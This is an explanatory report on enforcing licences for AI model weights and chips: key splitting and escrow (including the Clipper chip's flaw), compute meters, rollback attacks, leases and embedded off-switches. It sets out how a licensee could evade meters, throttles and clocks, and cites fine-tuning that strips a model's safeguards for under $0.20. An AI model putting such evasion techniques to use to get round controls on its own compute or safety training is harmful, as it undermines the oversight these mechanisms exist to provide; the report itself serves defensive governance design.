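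In the DeepMind paper *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing the model itself among several parties. Each party holds some of the weights, so none can run the model alone. They considered encrypted computation too slow for training large networks, so they asked how much protection splitting would give without it. They measured how much training a party would need to restore the model's original performance if it held part of the trained network and had either all the training data or the simulator in which the model had learned.

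A partner would have to do that much training to break the agreement. If recovery took half of the original training, for example, a partner in a model that cost $100 million to train could rebuild it for about $50 million. That may deter a partner with little money, but it is far weaker protection than a missing share in Shamir's scheme, which no amount of computing can replace. In the experiments, the difficulty of recovery depended more on which kind of weights were missing, and where in the network, than on how many. The networks were image classifiers and game-playing agents much smaller than current language models, so the results may not carry over.

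Other proposals give shares of control to governments. They mostly concern chips and training runs, but governments could hold shares of a model's key in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a plan in which the chips for a very large training run would start only after all parties had approved the work with cryptographic signatures. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare such "votes" and "vetoes" to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It would stop one actor from taking a dangerous step alone, but would also give every veto holder great power over technical progress.

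*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how many governments must sign a licence. A chip might accept a licence signed by any one of a group of governments, or require signatures from a majority or from all of them. If one signature is enough, the most permissive government sets the standard. If all must sign, any government can block a licence by refusing or by not answering.

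*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) gave multiparty control of training the lowest of four feasibility ratings, and nobody had built a working version by then. Ansari lists open questions such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not respond. To limit the power to withhold access, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer's model could run on another state's protected chips, with access that nobody can revoke. The state would get a dependable service without being able to copy the model, but the developer could no longer end the licence.

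### The Clipper chip

The United States government has tried split custody on a national scale. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and let police with a warrant decrypt them. This was a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a key, or the means to rebuild it, for later use. The Associated Press' *U.S. Sets Rules for Eavesdropping Technology* (1994) named the two custodians as NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division.

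Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the designers split between two agencies in a 2-of-2 scheme, so both components were needed to recover it. Each component was 80 bits long. Combining them by exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ, gave the key. If the key is 1011 and one component is a random 0110, the other is 1101. As the Department of Justice explained, knowing one component made decryption no easier than knowing neither. This was safer than giving each agency half of the key, which is how people often describe the arrangement, because an agency with 40 of the 80 bits would have had only about 1.1 trillion combinations left to try.

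*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how a wiretap would work. At the start of a call, each chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's own key) and a 16-bit checksum. The police would record the call, decrypt the field with a key common to all the chips, and send the serial number to the two agencies, which each held one component of the chip's key. With both components, the police could rebuild the chip's key, use it to decrypt the key for the call, and listen.

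The two agencies were less independent than the mathematics suggested. According to *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (1994), an account of a briefing by the National Security Agency, neither escrow agency would see the court order or check that the requested keys matched it. The police would certify on a form that they had legal authority, the prosecutor's office would confirm this separately, and the agencies would supply whatever keys the form listed. A false form that satisfied one agency would probably have satisfied the other.

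Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found the best-known flaw. A receiving chip checked the 128-bit field only by its checksum, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. The call would then go through with Clipper's strong encryption, but the field would contain no usable key for the police, even if the agencies had kept their keys perfectly secure. Blaze published the result as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). NIST's reply, *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), maintained that the system met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary.

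### The dispute over key escrow

NIST defended Clipper by pointing out that most Americans had minimal privacy protection on their calls, so an escrowed phone would be an improvement. In a 1994 article that Elon University has archived in part, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning warned that criminals would almost certainly adopt a strong standard that shut the government out. She expected the risk from stolen or misused keys to be negligible. In another passage archived there, she suggested that organisations might want escrow for their own protection, and that government orders and easier export could spread it through the market.

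AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip. Its telephone device sold for more than $1,000, while software could provide encryption at almost no extra cost. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum, because of that expense and the danger of a growing database of everyone's keys. Clipper was used too little to properly test Denning's forecast about stolen keys.

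When officials in the United States and Britain again asked for access to encrypted data, Abelson and colleagues argued against it. A corrupt employee or an intruder can steal keys from the organisation that holds them, and one theft can expose a great many people. They cited Greece as evidence that others can use access built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown parties there used a telephone switch's wiretapping feature to listen to 100 senior members of the government. They also argued that splitting keys or keeping them offline, the normal precautions for very valuable secrets, would be impractical if the police needed quick access.

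That last objection also applies to licensed models. A bank whose server fails wants the key within minutes, so its custodians have to keep their key shares online. Scheduled renewals are easier, because a custodian that has a week to answer can keep its share offline and have a person review each request.

Other objections to key escrow are much weaker for model keys. Clipper gave outsiders access to people's private conversations without their knowledge, whereas a model key opens the owner's own weights under an arrangement the licensee knows about and has agreed to. There are also far fewer keys to hold. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that many companies already escrow the keys to their own devices, and attribute much of the difficulty to extending this practice to the whole world. And while a Clipper customer could switch to cheap encryption software, a licensee that wants a particular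 closed model has no free substitute for it.

Holding model keys is harder in two respects. A custodian that withholds a model key can stop a bank's fraud checks, whereas a Clipper agency that withheld its component would have made a wiretap fail without the callers noticing. A leaked model key also remains useful to a thief for longer. Modern messaging systems delete each session's key after use, so a later theft does not expose old messages. A custodian has to keep the model key for as long as the licensee may need to restart the model, and anyone with a leaked key and the encrypted file can open the file years after the licence has ended.

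Abelson and colleagues asked whether the United States and China could ever agree on one escrow agent, and whether one government's request would be enough to obtain a key. A developer and a licensee in different countries have a similar problem, because a custodian in either country answers to that country's courts. They could spread the custodians of a 3-of-5 quorum over several countries, but the courts of any country with three of them could still order the key's release.

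## How use is metered and capped by a compute budget

The bank's licence allowed 3 billion tokens every 90 days, and a program on the bank's own server counted the tokens used. A compute budget like this also lets the model's owner charge by use.

In a 2024 report for RAND, Kulp and colleagues divided licensing schemes of this kind into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the licence states how much work a machine may do, the meter tracks that work, and the throttling action restricts the machine when it has no valid licence. In the bank's case, the licence is a signed message from the custodian granting 3 billion tokens, the meter is the program's token counter, and the throttle is the code that blocks further prompts.

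A throttle can also slow a machine without stopping it. Under the RAND report's scheme for chips, as Ansari describes it, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. An answer that used to take 10 seconds would then take about 17 minutes, which is too slow to be useful to a fraud analyst but still lets an engineer check that the machine works.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes budgets for chips and names forged licences as a key risk. A forged licence will fail the signature check unless the issuer's private key has leaked, so a dishonest licensee will do better to reuse an old licence, make the meter undercount or disable the throttle.

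### What to count

The program that runs the model can count requests and tokens directly, because it handles them. A chip can count its own clock cycles (the ticks that pace its work), arithmetic operations, data transfers and energy use, but it has no record of where one answer ends and the next begins.

| Unit | What it captures | How a licensee can get more out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The number of prompts answered | Pack many questions into one long prompt |
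| Tokens | The amount of text | If only output counts, feed in long documents and ask for one-word answers |
| Wall-clock time | How long the model is available, busy or idle | Run more requests at once, or set the clock back |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip is running | Do more work per cycle, for example with less precise numbers |
| Operations | The arithmetic, which is most of the work of running a model | Move the arithmetic to a part of the chip that the meter does not cover |
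| Memory traffic | How often the chip reads the weights | Answer many requests together, so that one reading serves them all |
| Energy | Everything the chip does | Run the chip at a slower, more efficient speed, or tamper with the sensor |

Some ways to get more tokens from a compute budget are ordinary good engineering. To produce one token, a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each has to read about 70 gigabytes from memory. If it serves 64 users together, each read produces 64 tokens, so the traffic falls to about 1.1 gigabytes per token (leaving aside the data that each conversation needs). An owner that set a budget for memory traffic by testing the model with one user would therefore allow up to 64 times as many tokens as it intended.

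Counting operations measures the work more directly, but the meter has to cover every hardware unit that performs them. O'Gara and colleagues list separate counts for floating-point units, which do high-accuracy arithmetic, and integer units, which do high-speed arithmetic. A licensee could avoid a meter that covered only the floating-point units by converting the model to integer arithmetic.

The parties must also agree on which operations count. During training, chips often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that its operator declares as 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A licensee that set its budget by the declared figure would run out two-thirds of the way through training.

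Tokens are the natural unit for metering a model licence. Customers already pay for hosted models by the token, and the bank can estimate its needs from the number of cases its analysts handle. Input and output tokens should have separate prices or limits because they place different loads on the machine. Most proposals for regulators to license chips use cycles or operations instead, because a chip may also run programs that don't process tokens.

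### Counting inside the protected program

The simplest meter for a licensed model is a counter in the approved program. The program produces the tokens, so it can count them without relying on the bank's operating system. The count sits in protected memory, out of reach of the bank's administrators, and attestation would expose any change to the counting code.

A program that relied on the GPU's own counters would be less secure, because whoever controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress them, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). A time limit has a similar weakness if the program gets the time from the host.

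To grant a budget, the custodian signs an allowance that states the number of tokens and includes a nonce from the running program. The program checks the signature, adds the tokens to its balance and subtracts tokens as it processes them. The licensee cannot submit the same allowance twice, because the program accepts each nonce only once. It also cannot use one allowance on two servers, because each server's program generates its own nonce.

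This works as long as the program keeps running, but a restart wipes the protected memory, including the balance. The program therefore has to save the balance elsewhere, and the obvious place is the bank's disk.

### Rollback attacks and counters that only go up

Suppose the program encrypts and signs a record of its balance and saves it to disk once a day. On day 3, an administrator copies the file, which records that the analysts have used 105 million tokens. On day 86, the budget runs out and the program stops. The administrator replaces the latest record with the copy from day 3 and restarts the server. The signature is valid because the approved program wrote that record, so the bank has almost 2.9 billion tokens to use again.

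In a rollback attack, the administrator replaces the current usage record with an old copy. Encrypting and signing the record don't prevent this, because the administrator doesn't need to read or alter it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, makes the same point about a chip's record of the licences it has used. A signature would prevent simple changes to that record, but an attacker could still reload an old one.

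The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a hardware counter whose value can only rise and is kept when the power is off. Each time the program saves its balance, it raises the counter by one and writes the new value into the record. On day 86 the counter stands at 86 but the copied record contains 3, so the program rejects the record.

The counter cannot be updated after every token, because writing to permanent memory is slow and eventually wears it out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving at regular intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save if the power fails. The bank uses about 1.5 million tokens an hour. Without the capacitor, an administrator who cut the power just before each save could use up to that many tokens uncounted each time. The program could offset this by deducting 1.5 million tokens at every start, which would use up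 0.05% of an honest bank's budget per restart.

A badly timed power cut can also harm an honest licensee. If the power fails after the counter has risen but before the new record reaches the disk, the bank has only the old record, and the program treats this as an attack. The custodian then needs a way to restore the balance and has to decide whether to believe the bank's explanation.

If a machine has no trustworthy counter, the custodian can keep the balance. The bank's program already has to contact the key broker at every launch, so the custodian could issue the budget in portions of 100 million tokens and deduct each portion from the total when issuing it. The program would save nothing to disk, so there would be nothing to roll back. After a restart it would start at zero and request another portion. At the bank's usual rate a portion lasts just under three days, and a restart could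 waste at most 3.3% of the 90-day budget. Smaller portions would waste less but make the bank more dependent on its connection to the custodian. A site with no outside connection would still need a local counter.

### DeepContract, a working system for small models

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *DeepContract*, a system that enforces a usage contract from inside a TEE. It is meant to let an owner deploy a model on a user's machine without revealing the weights, and grant or revoke the right to use it at any time.

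The owner and the user first sign a contract. The owner then uses its terms to generate an encryption key, an encrypted copy of the model and the program that will run in the user's TEE. The program's code includes the contract's authorisation period and the interval between checks, so a user who lengthened either would change the program's measurement, which the owner could detect. As the program answers requests, it reports its current usage to the owner.

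DeepContract ran on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early kind of TEE with 128 megabytes of protected memory. That is too small even for older image-recognition networks such as VGG16, which takes up 500 megabytes. DeepContract therefore loads encrypted weights only as it needs them. It checks, decrypts and uses them in a pipeline of overlapping steps, and its peak memory use always stayed within the limit in the tests.

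Instead of using standard encryption, Zhuang and colleagues scrambled the weights in each layer with the baker map, a mathematical rule that cuts, stretches and stacks a block of numbers like dough. Decryption was 8.9 times as fast as with DeepLock and 2.4 times as fast as with Chaotic Weights, both earlier schemes. They also tested whether a thief could repair the scrambled model by training it further. Even with 25% to 30% of the original training data, this did not restore acceptable accuracy. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried, and standard ciphers have survived far more scrutiny.

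The protection made the model 23% slower than Occlumency, a system that also runs a model inside SGX but doesn't protect its weights. At more relaxed security levels, it was 8% to 13% slower. NVIDIA measured smaller losses of up to 7.5% on its own protected GPUs, though the two tests used very different hardware and models.

DeepContract shows that an owner can build a limit into the program and have it enforced on someone else's machine. The limit is a period of time, so a user with a faster computer gets more answers for the same licence. DeepContract's models were hundreds of times smaller than a language model with 70 billion weights. At that larger size, its method of feeding weights through a small protected memory would be very slow, so current designs use GPUs with large protected memories instead.

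### Petrie's licence for a chip

A chip can also meter its own use, whatever program it runs. Petrie's 2024 design, offline licensing, was for governments that want to control exported AI chips. It puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, so a manufacturer could add it to existing chips with an update.

The regulator signs each licence, a small file containing the chip's device ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

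The chip handles the licence as follows:

1. When it starts, it verifies its firmware and looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for instance, is not) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
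4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

The chip blocks all computation without a valid licence. Petrie chose clock cycles to measure use because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track time in use, which keeps the rule simple. A chip probably has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect tampering. Cycles give only coarse control, but the aim was to turn chips on or off, so finer limits were unnecessary.

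| Hardware feature | Why the design needs it | Petrie's rating of its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops the owner loading altered firmware, or an old version without the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that is hard to modify | Stores the device ID and the record of used licences | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
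| Attestation of firmware version and licence use | Shows the regulator that the chip has the update and that its owner is not hoarding licences | Medium |
| Several independent meters | Makes it harder to falsify the count | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals physical attacks to an inspector, or destroys the chip | Medium |

NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 GPU describes firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 must have secure permanent memory, since rollback protection depends on it, but could not establish how much is free. A chip might record used licences by permanently burning fuses, of which perhaps tens or hundreds are unused. If it had 100 spare fuses, burned one for each licence, and each licence lasted 5.8 days, it would run out after about 19 months. Frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner, because any unused allowance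 is lost when the power goes off. Larger allowances would make the fuses last longer but give the regulator fewer chances to refuse a renewal.

The alternative is for the chip to request authorisation each time it starts, with a nonce in the request. Petrie's later hardware design works this way, and its allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The chip therefore needs no record of past licences, and an attacker gains nothing by rolling back its state.

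Physical attacks are the main weakness of the firmware version. An attacker might tamper with the meter's signal wires, or find a way to run the chip without triggering the comparison between the meter and the allowance. Petrie suggests that a chip should forfeit the rest of its budget if its meters give different readings. He expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. This should somewhat reassure a government worried about large training runs, but it should reassure a model owner much less, because a licensee needs to defeat the meter only on the few chips that run the model.

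### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold processors with a built-in licence and meter. It announced the scheme in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. Customers bought a Xeon server processor with some features switched off and could then pay to use them. The features were mostly accelerators for tasks such as moving or compressing data. According to TechSpot, they also included SGX, a trusted execution environment (TEE), so Intel was licensing a TEE much as a model owner would license a model that runs inside one.

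Intel offered a single payment that activated a feature permanently, or pay-per-use through suppliers such as HPE and Lenovo. Intel (2022) documents a master counter that only goes up and records how long the processor has been powered on, in seconds by default. Other counters cover individual features. The processor reports all the counters in a "meter certificate", along with its identification number. It can sign a fingerprint of the certificate, which lets a supplier check that the customer has not edited the figures. The master counter has 32 bits, enough for 136 years of seconds, so a customer could not reset it by letting it run past its maximum.

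The scheme did not last. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Critics had objected to paying extra for circuits already inside processors they had bought. It is unclear whether many customers used the scheme.

Intel On Demand shows that a chip maker can put a signed meter into a commercial product. It is weaker evidence about security, because a customer who cheated would have gained only faster data handling, which is worth far less than the use of a frontier model. The objection to paying twice would also apply to a budget on AI chips that a customer already owns. That objection is weaker against a budget on a model, because the licensee has paid only to use the weights within the agreed limit.

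### On-chip metering in 2026

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and that deployment could begin within a year. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering of AI work as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the metering, and that widespread adoption would take another 4 years. If the firms had started in April 2026, adoption would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

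The cheapest approach is to adapt the counters that GPUs already have. The H100's counters track operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Engineers designed them to find faults and improve speed, and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. They might still serve as a second check on a licensee with a reputation to lose. The owner of the bank's model could compare the program's token count with the GPU's operation count and ask about any large gap.

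Petrie's later design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each keeping its own allowance. According to Ansari, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of them, but no single barrier protects them all. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would instead put one "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect, but a single successful attack on it would defeat the whole scheme. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down.

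Monfared and colleagues sought to estimate GPU use without trusting the GPU or its host. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the reply. One type of puzzle requires finding an input whose cryptographic fingerprint falls below a target. If one input in a million qualifies, this takes a million attempts on average, but the verifier can check the answer with a single calculation. Another type uses large matrix multiplications, which make up over 90% of the arithmetic in language models. A GPU does these much faster than an ordinary processor. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with other work or that a slower machine did the calculation.

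The time a GPU takes to answer computational puzzles can indicate how busy it is. Researchers tested this alongside real workloads, including a running language model, and found that the timing reflected the GPU's load. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proof. Using this method to enforce a licence would also take up GPU capacity. To limit a licensee to half of a GPU's capacity, a verifier would have to fill the other half with puzzles, and the licensee would pay for the electricity. A late answer also does not show how many tokens a model produced. For now, a token counter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is more practical for a model owner, although it depends on the TEE remaining secure.

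### What 10²⁰ operations buy

To see what a budget in operations means in practice, take a dense model with 70 billion weights. "Dense" means that the model uses all its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so generating a token costs about

2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations.

A budget of 10²⁰ operations then buys

10²⁰ / (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7 × 10⁸ tokens,

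or about 700 million. The bank's analysts, at 35 million tokens a day, would use this up in 20 days. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could do all the work in 250,000 seconds, which is 69 hours.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, takes about three times as much computation per token as ordinary use. The model processes the text as usual, then works backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change. This second step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first.

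| Use of the budget | Operations per token | Tokens for 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 710 million |
| Fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 240 million |
| Fine-tuning with half as many operations again for repeated calculations | 6.3 × 10¹¹ | 160 million |

These are approximations. The rule leaves out the extra work that long prompts require, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they produce more tokens for the same budget. The meter would still read 10²⁰ in all three cases.

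### Why a budget does not prevent fine-tuning

A budget limits the amount of work, whatever its purpose. That is enough if the owner only cares about payment, but it does little to stop a licensee from removing the model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with only ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Suppose each example is 500 tokens long and the training goes through the set five times. Training the 70-billion-weight model on these 25,000 tokens would take about 10¹⁶ operations, which is 0.01% of the budget, or 26 seconds on the chip. The bank's ordinary work uses that much compute every three minutes. A budget small enough to prevent this training would be too small for the analysts' work.

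More kinds of meters might give some indication of what the compute is used for. Ansari reports that software trained on power, network and memory readings identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The readings came from users who were not trying to hide their work, and researchers have not systematically tested such software against people who are. A 26-second fine-tuning run would also leave very little to detect.

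The approved program prevents fine-tuning, however much of the budget remains, if its code has no function for changing the weights or loading additional ones. Attestation would expose a licensee that added such a function later. Source code reviewers should therefore look for any way a licensee could alter the model, including small add-on files of extra weights, which developers often use to adapt a model cheaply.

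Some licensees will have good reasons to fine-tune. The bank might want to train the model on its past fraud cases, which it cannot send to the developer. The parties could approve a program with a training function, but this would bring back much of the risk. Qi and colleagues removed safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the attack does not require a copy of the weights. A safer program would test the altered model inside the TEE and run it only if it passed, though the owner would then be relying on the quality of the tests.

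Approved code helps much less against distillation, because a licensee that collects answers to train another model sends prompts just as the analysts do. In that case, a cap on volume does limit how many answers the licensee can collect.

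## How a licence is ended remotely

A compute budget stops the bank's model after a fixed amount of work. The developer may want to stop it sooner, for example if the bank misses a payment or an employee sells access to outsiders. The server is in the bank's building, so any instruction from the developer has to arrive over a network the bank controls.

### Why a stop message is unreliable

The obvious method is to send the program a signed order to shut down, but the bank could keep the order from arriving. The signature would prevent a rival from forging the order, but an administrator could still block the developer's messages at the firewall or unplug a cable. The program would then receive nothing, just as it does when nobody has ordered a stop.

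Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring permission is the only reliable way to switch a device off remotely, because its owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" it. Petrie makes a similar point about smuggled chips, which may be offline, shielded from radio signals and in an unknown place. Both proposals use a dead-man's switch, a lock that stops the machine unless fresh approval keeps arriving. If a bank blocked the messages, it would also block the approvals it needs to keep the machine running.

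Expiry shifts the risk of an unreliable network from the developer to the licensee, because a lost renewal message stops a model that the licensee has paid for. When revocation depends on a stop message instead, losing that message leaves a revoked model running.

A stop message is useful alongside expiry because it can work within seconds. A bank that found an intruder on its own server would probably want the message to get through. If a licensee blocks the message, the developer can wait for the permission to run out.

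### What stops a model that is already running

Withholding a key does not stop a program that already has it. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* for the virtual-machine edition of its architecture includes a check in which the model provider disables the model's key. The expected result is that decryption "fails during boot or startup", and the appendix of the same name for the container edition gives the same result. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* describes "emergency disablement" as stopping key release, and requires a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. It does not mention halting a program that is already running.

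NVIDIA's key-release flow ends when the model starts accepting requests, with no later renewal. If an owner implemented only that flow, a revoked model would keep running until something restarted it.

A server must obtain the key again after a restart. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the weights are readable only in protected memory, and any temporary readable files disappear at shutdown. A crash, a power cut or an update that required a restart would therefore put the revocation into effect. A licensee that expected the custodian to refuse the key could avoid restarting, perhaps for months, by postponing updates and keeping the server on backup power.

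An honest licensee could also discover a revocation by accident. For example, during a dispute over fees, an administrator might restart a frozen server and find that the program cannot get its key. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes emergency access that lets the operator relaunch the virtual machine but does not include the model's keys. The logs record why a key release failed, so the administrator can tell a refusal from a broken key service.

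In NVIDIA's architecture, the owner builds the program that runs the model and can therefore close this gap by adding code that requests permission at regular intervals and shuts the model down if none arrives. The bank could not remove this code without changing the program's measurement.

Another NVIDIA design, *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, is for the company's software for training models across several organisations. It lists attestation at runtime as well as measurement at start-up. Repeated attestation could show the custodian that the software had changed, but the model would stop only if the program shut down when the custodian withheld approval.

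### Leases and heartbeats

To renew a lease, the program sends the custodian a nonce and fresh attestation evidence. The custodian checks the evidence and returns a signed permission that contains the nonce and the length of the new lease. The program checks the signature and resets its timer. If the timer runs out before the lease is renewed, the program erases the key and the readable weights, then stops. When the lease is so short that the program renews it every few minutes, the renewal requests act as a heartbeat, which is what engineers often call a message that a machine sends at regular intervals.

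The new lease should start when the program sends its request, not when the reply arrives. Otherwise the bank could hold back a signed renewal and deliver it just before the old lease expired. If the lease lasted 24 hours and the program requested a new one after 12, the bank could gain up to 12 hours.

Renewal also lets the custodian inspect the machine again. If the owner finds a flaw in an old version of the program, the custodian can refuse to renew that version, so the owner doesn't have to wait for a restart. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a similar use for chip licences. A regulator could refuse to renew them until auditors had received evidence that the chips' recent work followed the rules.

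If the custodian refuses, it should send a signed refusal with a reason. The program would stop at the same time without one, but the bank's staff would not know whether to call a network engineer or a lawyer.

### Clocks that the licensee cannot set

The program has to measure how much time has passed, but the bank controls the server's ordinary clock. An administrator could keep a 24-hour lease going indefinitely by setting that clock back a day every evening. Petrie and Aarne therefore list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their chip controls, and want the security processor to have a reliable real-time clock.

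The custodian could include the time in its signed messages, but the bank can delay them, so a message stamped 9:00 shows only that it is now 9:00 or later. It is better for the program to start a timer when it sends its nonce, using a counter inside the processor that the bank's administrators cannot reset. The program then has to measure only the hours elapsed, not the date. A restart clears the timer, but it also clears the key, so the program has to contact the custodian before it can run again.

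The counter should keep running while the program is paused. If it stopped, the bank could pause the program every night and spread a 24-hour lease over two or three days. The model would then still be available after the developer expected it to stop, although the bank would gain no extra computing time.

### How long a lease should be

Suppose the bank has a 24-hour lease, and the program requests a renewal every 12 hours and keeps trying if it gets no reply. The model can run for another 24 hours if the developer revokes permission just after a renewal, or another 12 if the developer revokes it just before the next one.

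A network failure can also stop the model, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. The model stops 12 to 24 hours after the failure begins, depending on how recently the licence was renewed.

For a lease of length L and a renewal every R hours:

longest run after revocation = L

longest outage the model is sure to survive = L − R.

The table applies this to other leases, each renewed halfway through its term. The token figures are based on the assumption that the bank keeps using 35 million tokens a day.

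| Lease | Longest run after revocation | Outage the model is sure to survive | Tokens the bank could still use | Renewals in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 million | 4,320 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 35 million | 180 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 245 million | 26 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1.05 billion | 6 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 3 billion (the full cap) | 2 |

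Renewing the lease more often protects the customer from outages without delaying revocation. If the program renewed its 24-hour lease every hour, the model would keep running through any outage of up to 23 hours, and the developer could still end the licence within 24 hours. The program would send 24 messages a day instead of two, which is trivial for an automatic service but not for custodians who review each request by hand.

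However, no schedule can make L − R larger than L, so a developer cannot offer a lease that survives a three-day outage and also guarantee that a revoked model will stop within a day. The program receives no renewal whether its connection is blocked or broken, so it cannot distinguish the two.

The right lease length depends on why the developer might want to revoke the licence. If the bank hadn't paid a bill, a week's delay would let it use at most 245 million more tokens, about 8% of its 90-day cap. If someone were using the model to attack a power grid, an hour might be too long. A licensee that knew its lease was ending could also run the model at full capacity until then, so the custodian should release only part of the compute budget with each renewal.

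A very short lease also means that one failure at the custodian can cut off many customers. If the custodian's systems went down at 6 p.m. on a Friday and came back at 8 a.m. on Monday, every licensee with a 24-hour lease would lose its model by Saturday evening. Licensees with seven-day leases renewed halfway through might not notice. Petrie recommends that chip licences last long enough, for example several days, for people to restore contact another way, such as by satellite link or a hand-carried storage device.

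The parties could also vary the length of the lease. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless they install a firmware update about every three months, and the authorities can shorten or lengthen that interval. Under a lease, a shorter period takes effect only at the next renewal, so a developer that granted 90 days and became worried on day 2 would still have to wait for that lease to run out.

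### Sites with no outside connection

An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, so it cannot renew a lease automatically. Instead, the program can write its nonce and evidence to a storage device, which a staff member takes to a connected computer and uses to bring back the custodian's signed reply. With a 90-day lease, one trip every 45 days would be enough, but the developer might have to wait 90 days for a revocation to take effect.

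Putting the key service inside the site makes restarts easier but revocation harder. With NVIDIA's on-premises key service, for example, a server could get its key without contacting anything outside the site. If the developer later wanted to disable the key, someone would have to bring the new policy into the building, and the licensee could refuse to let them in. The developer would again be relying on a stop message. Avoiding this would require giving the key service its own lease or stationing the custodian's staff at the site.

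Some isolated sites also restrict what data may leave. A nonce looks random, so a security officer can't tell a genuine one from a piece of encrypted secret data. This hardly matters for a single program, because a nonce is usually only 16 or 32 bytes long and the officer can check the rest of the message. It matters more for chips that send thousands of nonces at once.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

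In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes building a dead-man's switch into the circuits of an AI chip. Petrie's earlier firmware design depended on a small number of checks, and an attacker might need to defeat only one. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack of this kind on secure boot, the check a chip makes on its firmware before starting. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip isn't protected against this, the check can wrongly pass.

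The embedded design instead puts thousands of independent "security blocks" on each chip. Each block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, its allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then raises its allowance.
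5. It subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero, it blocks further operations.

Each block controls a small job that the chip cannot do without. For example, the job might be to send a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if the digit is 1. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the jobs they control.

The chip doesn't need a trusted clock, because each block counts operations. However, a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance. A licence for a day's work could therefore remain usable weeks after the authoriser decided to revoke it.

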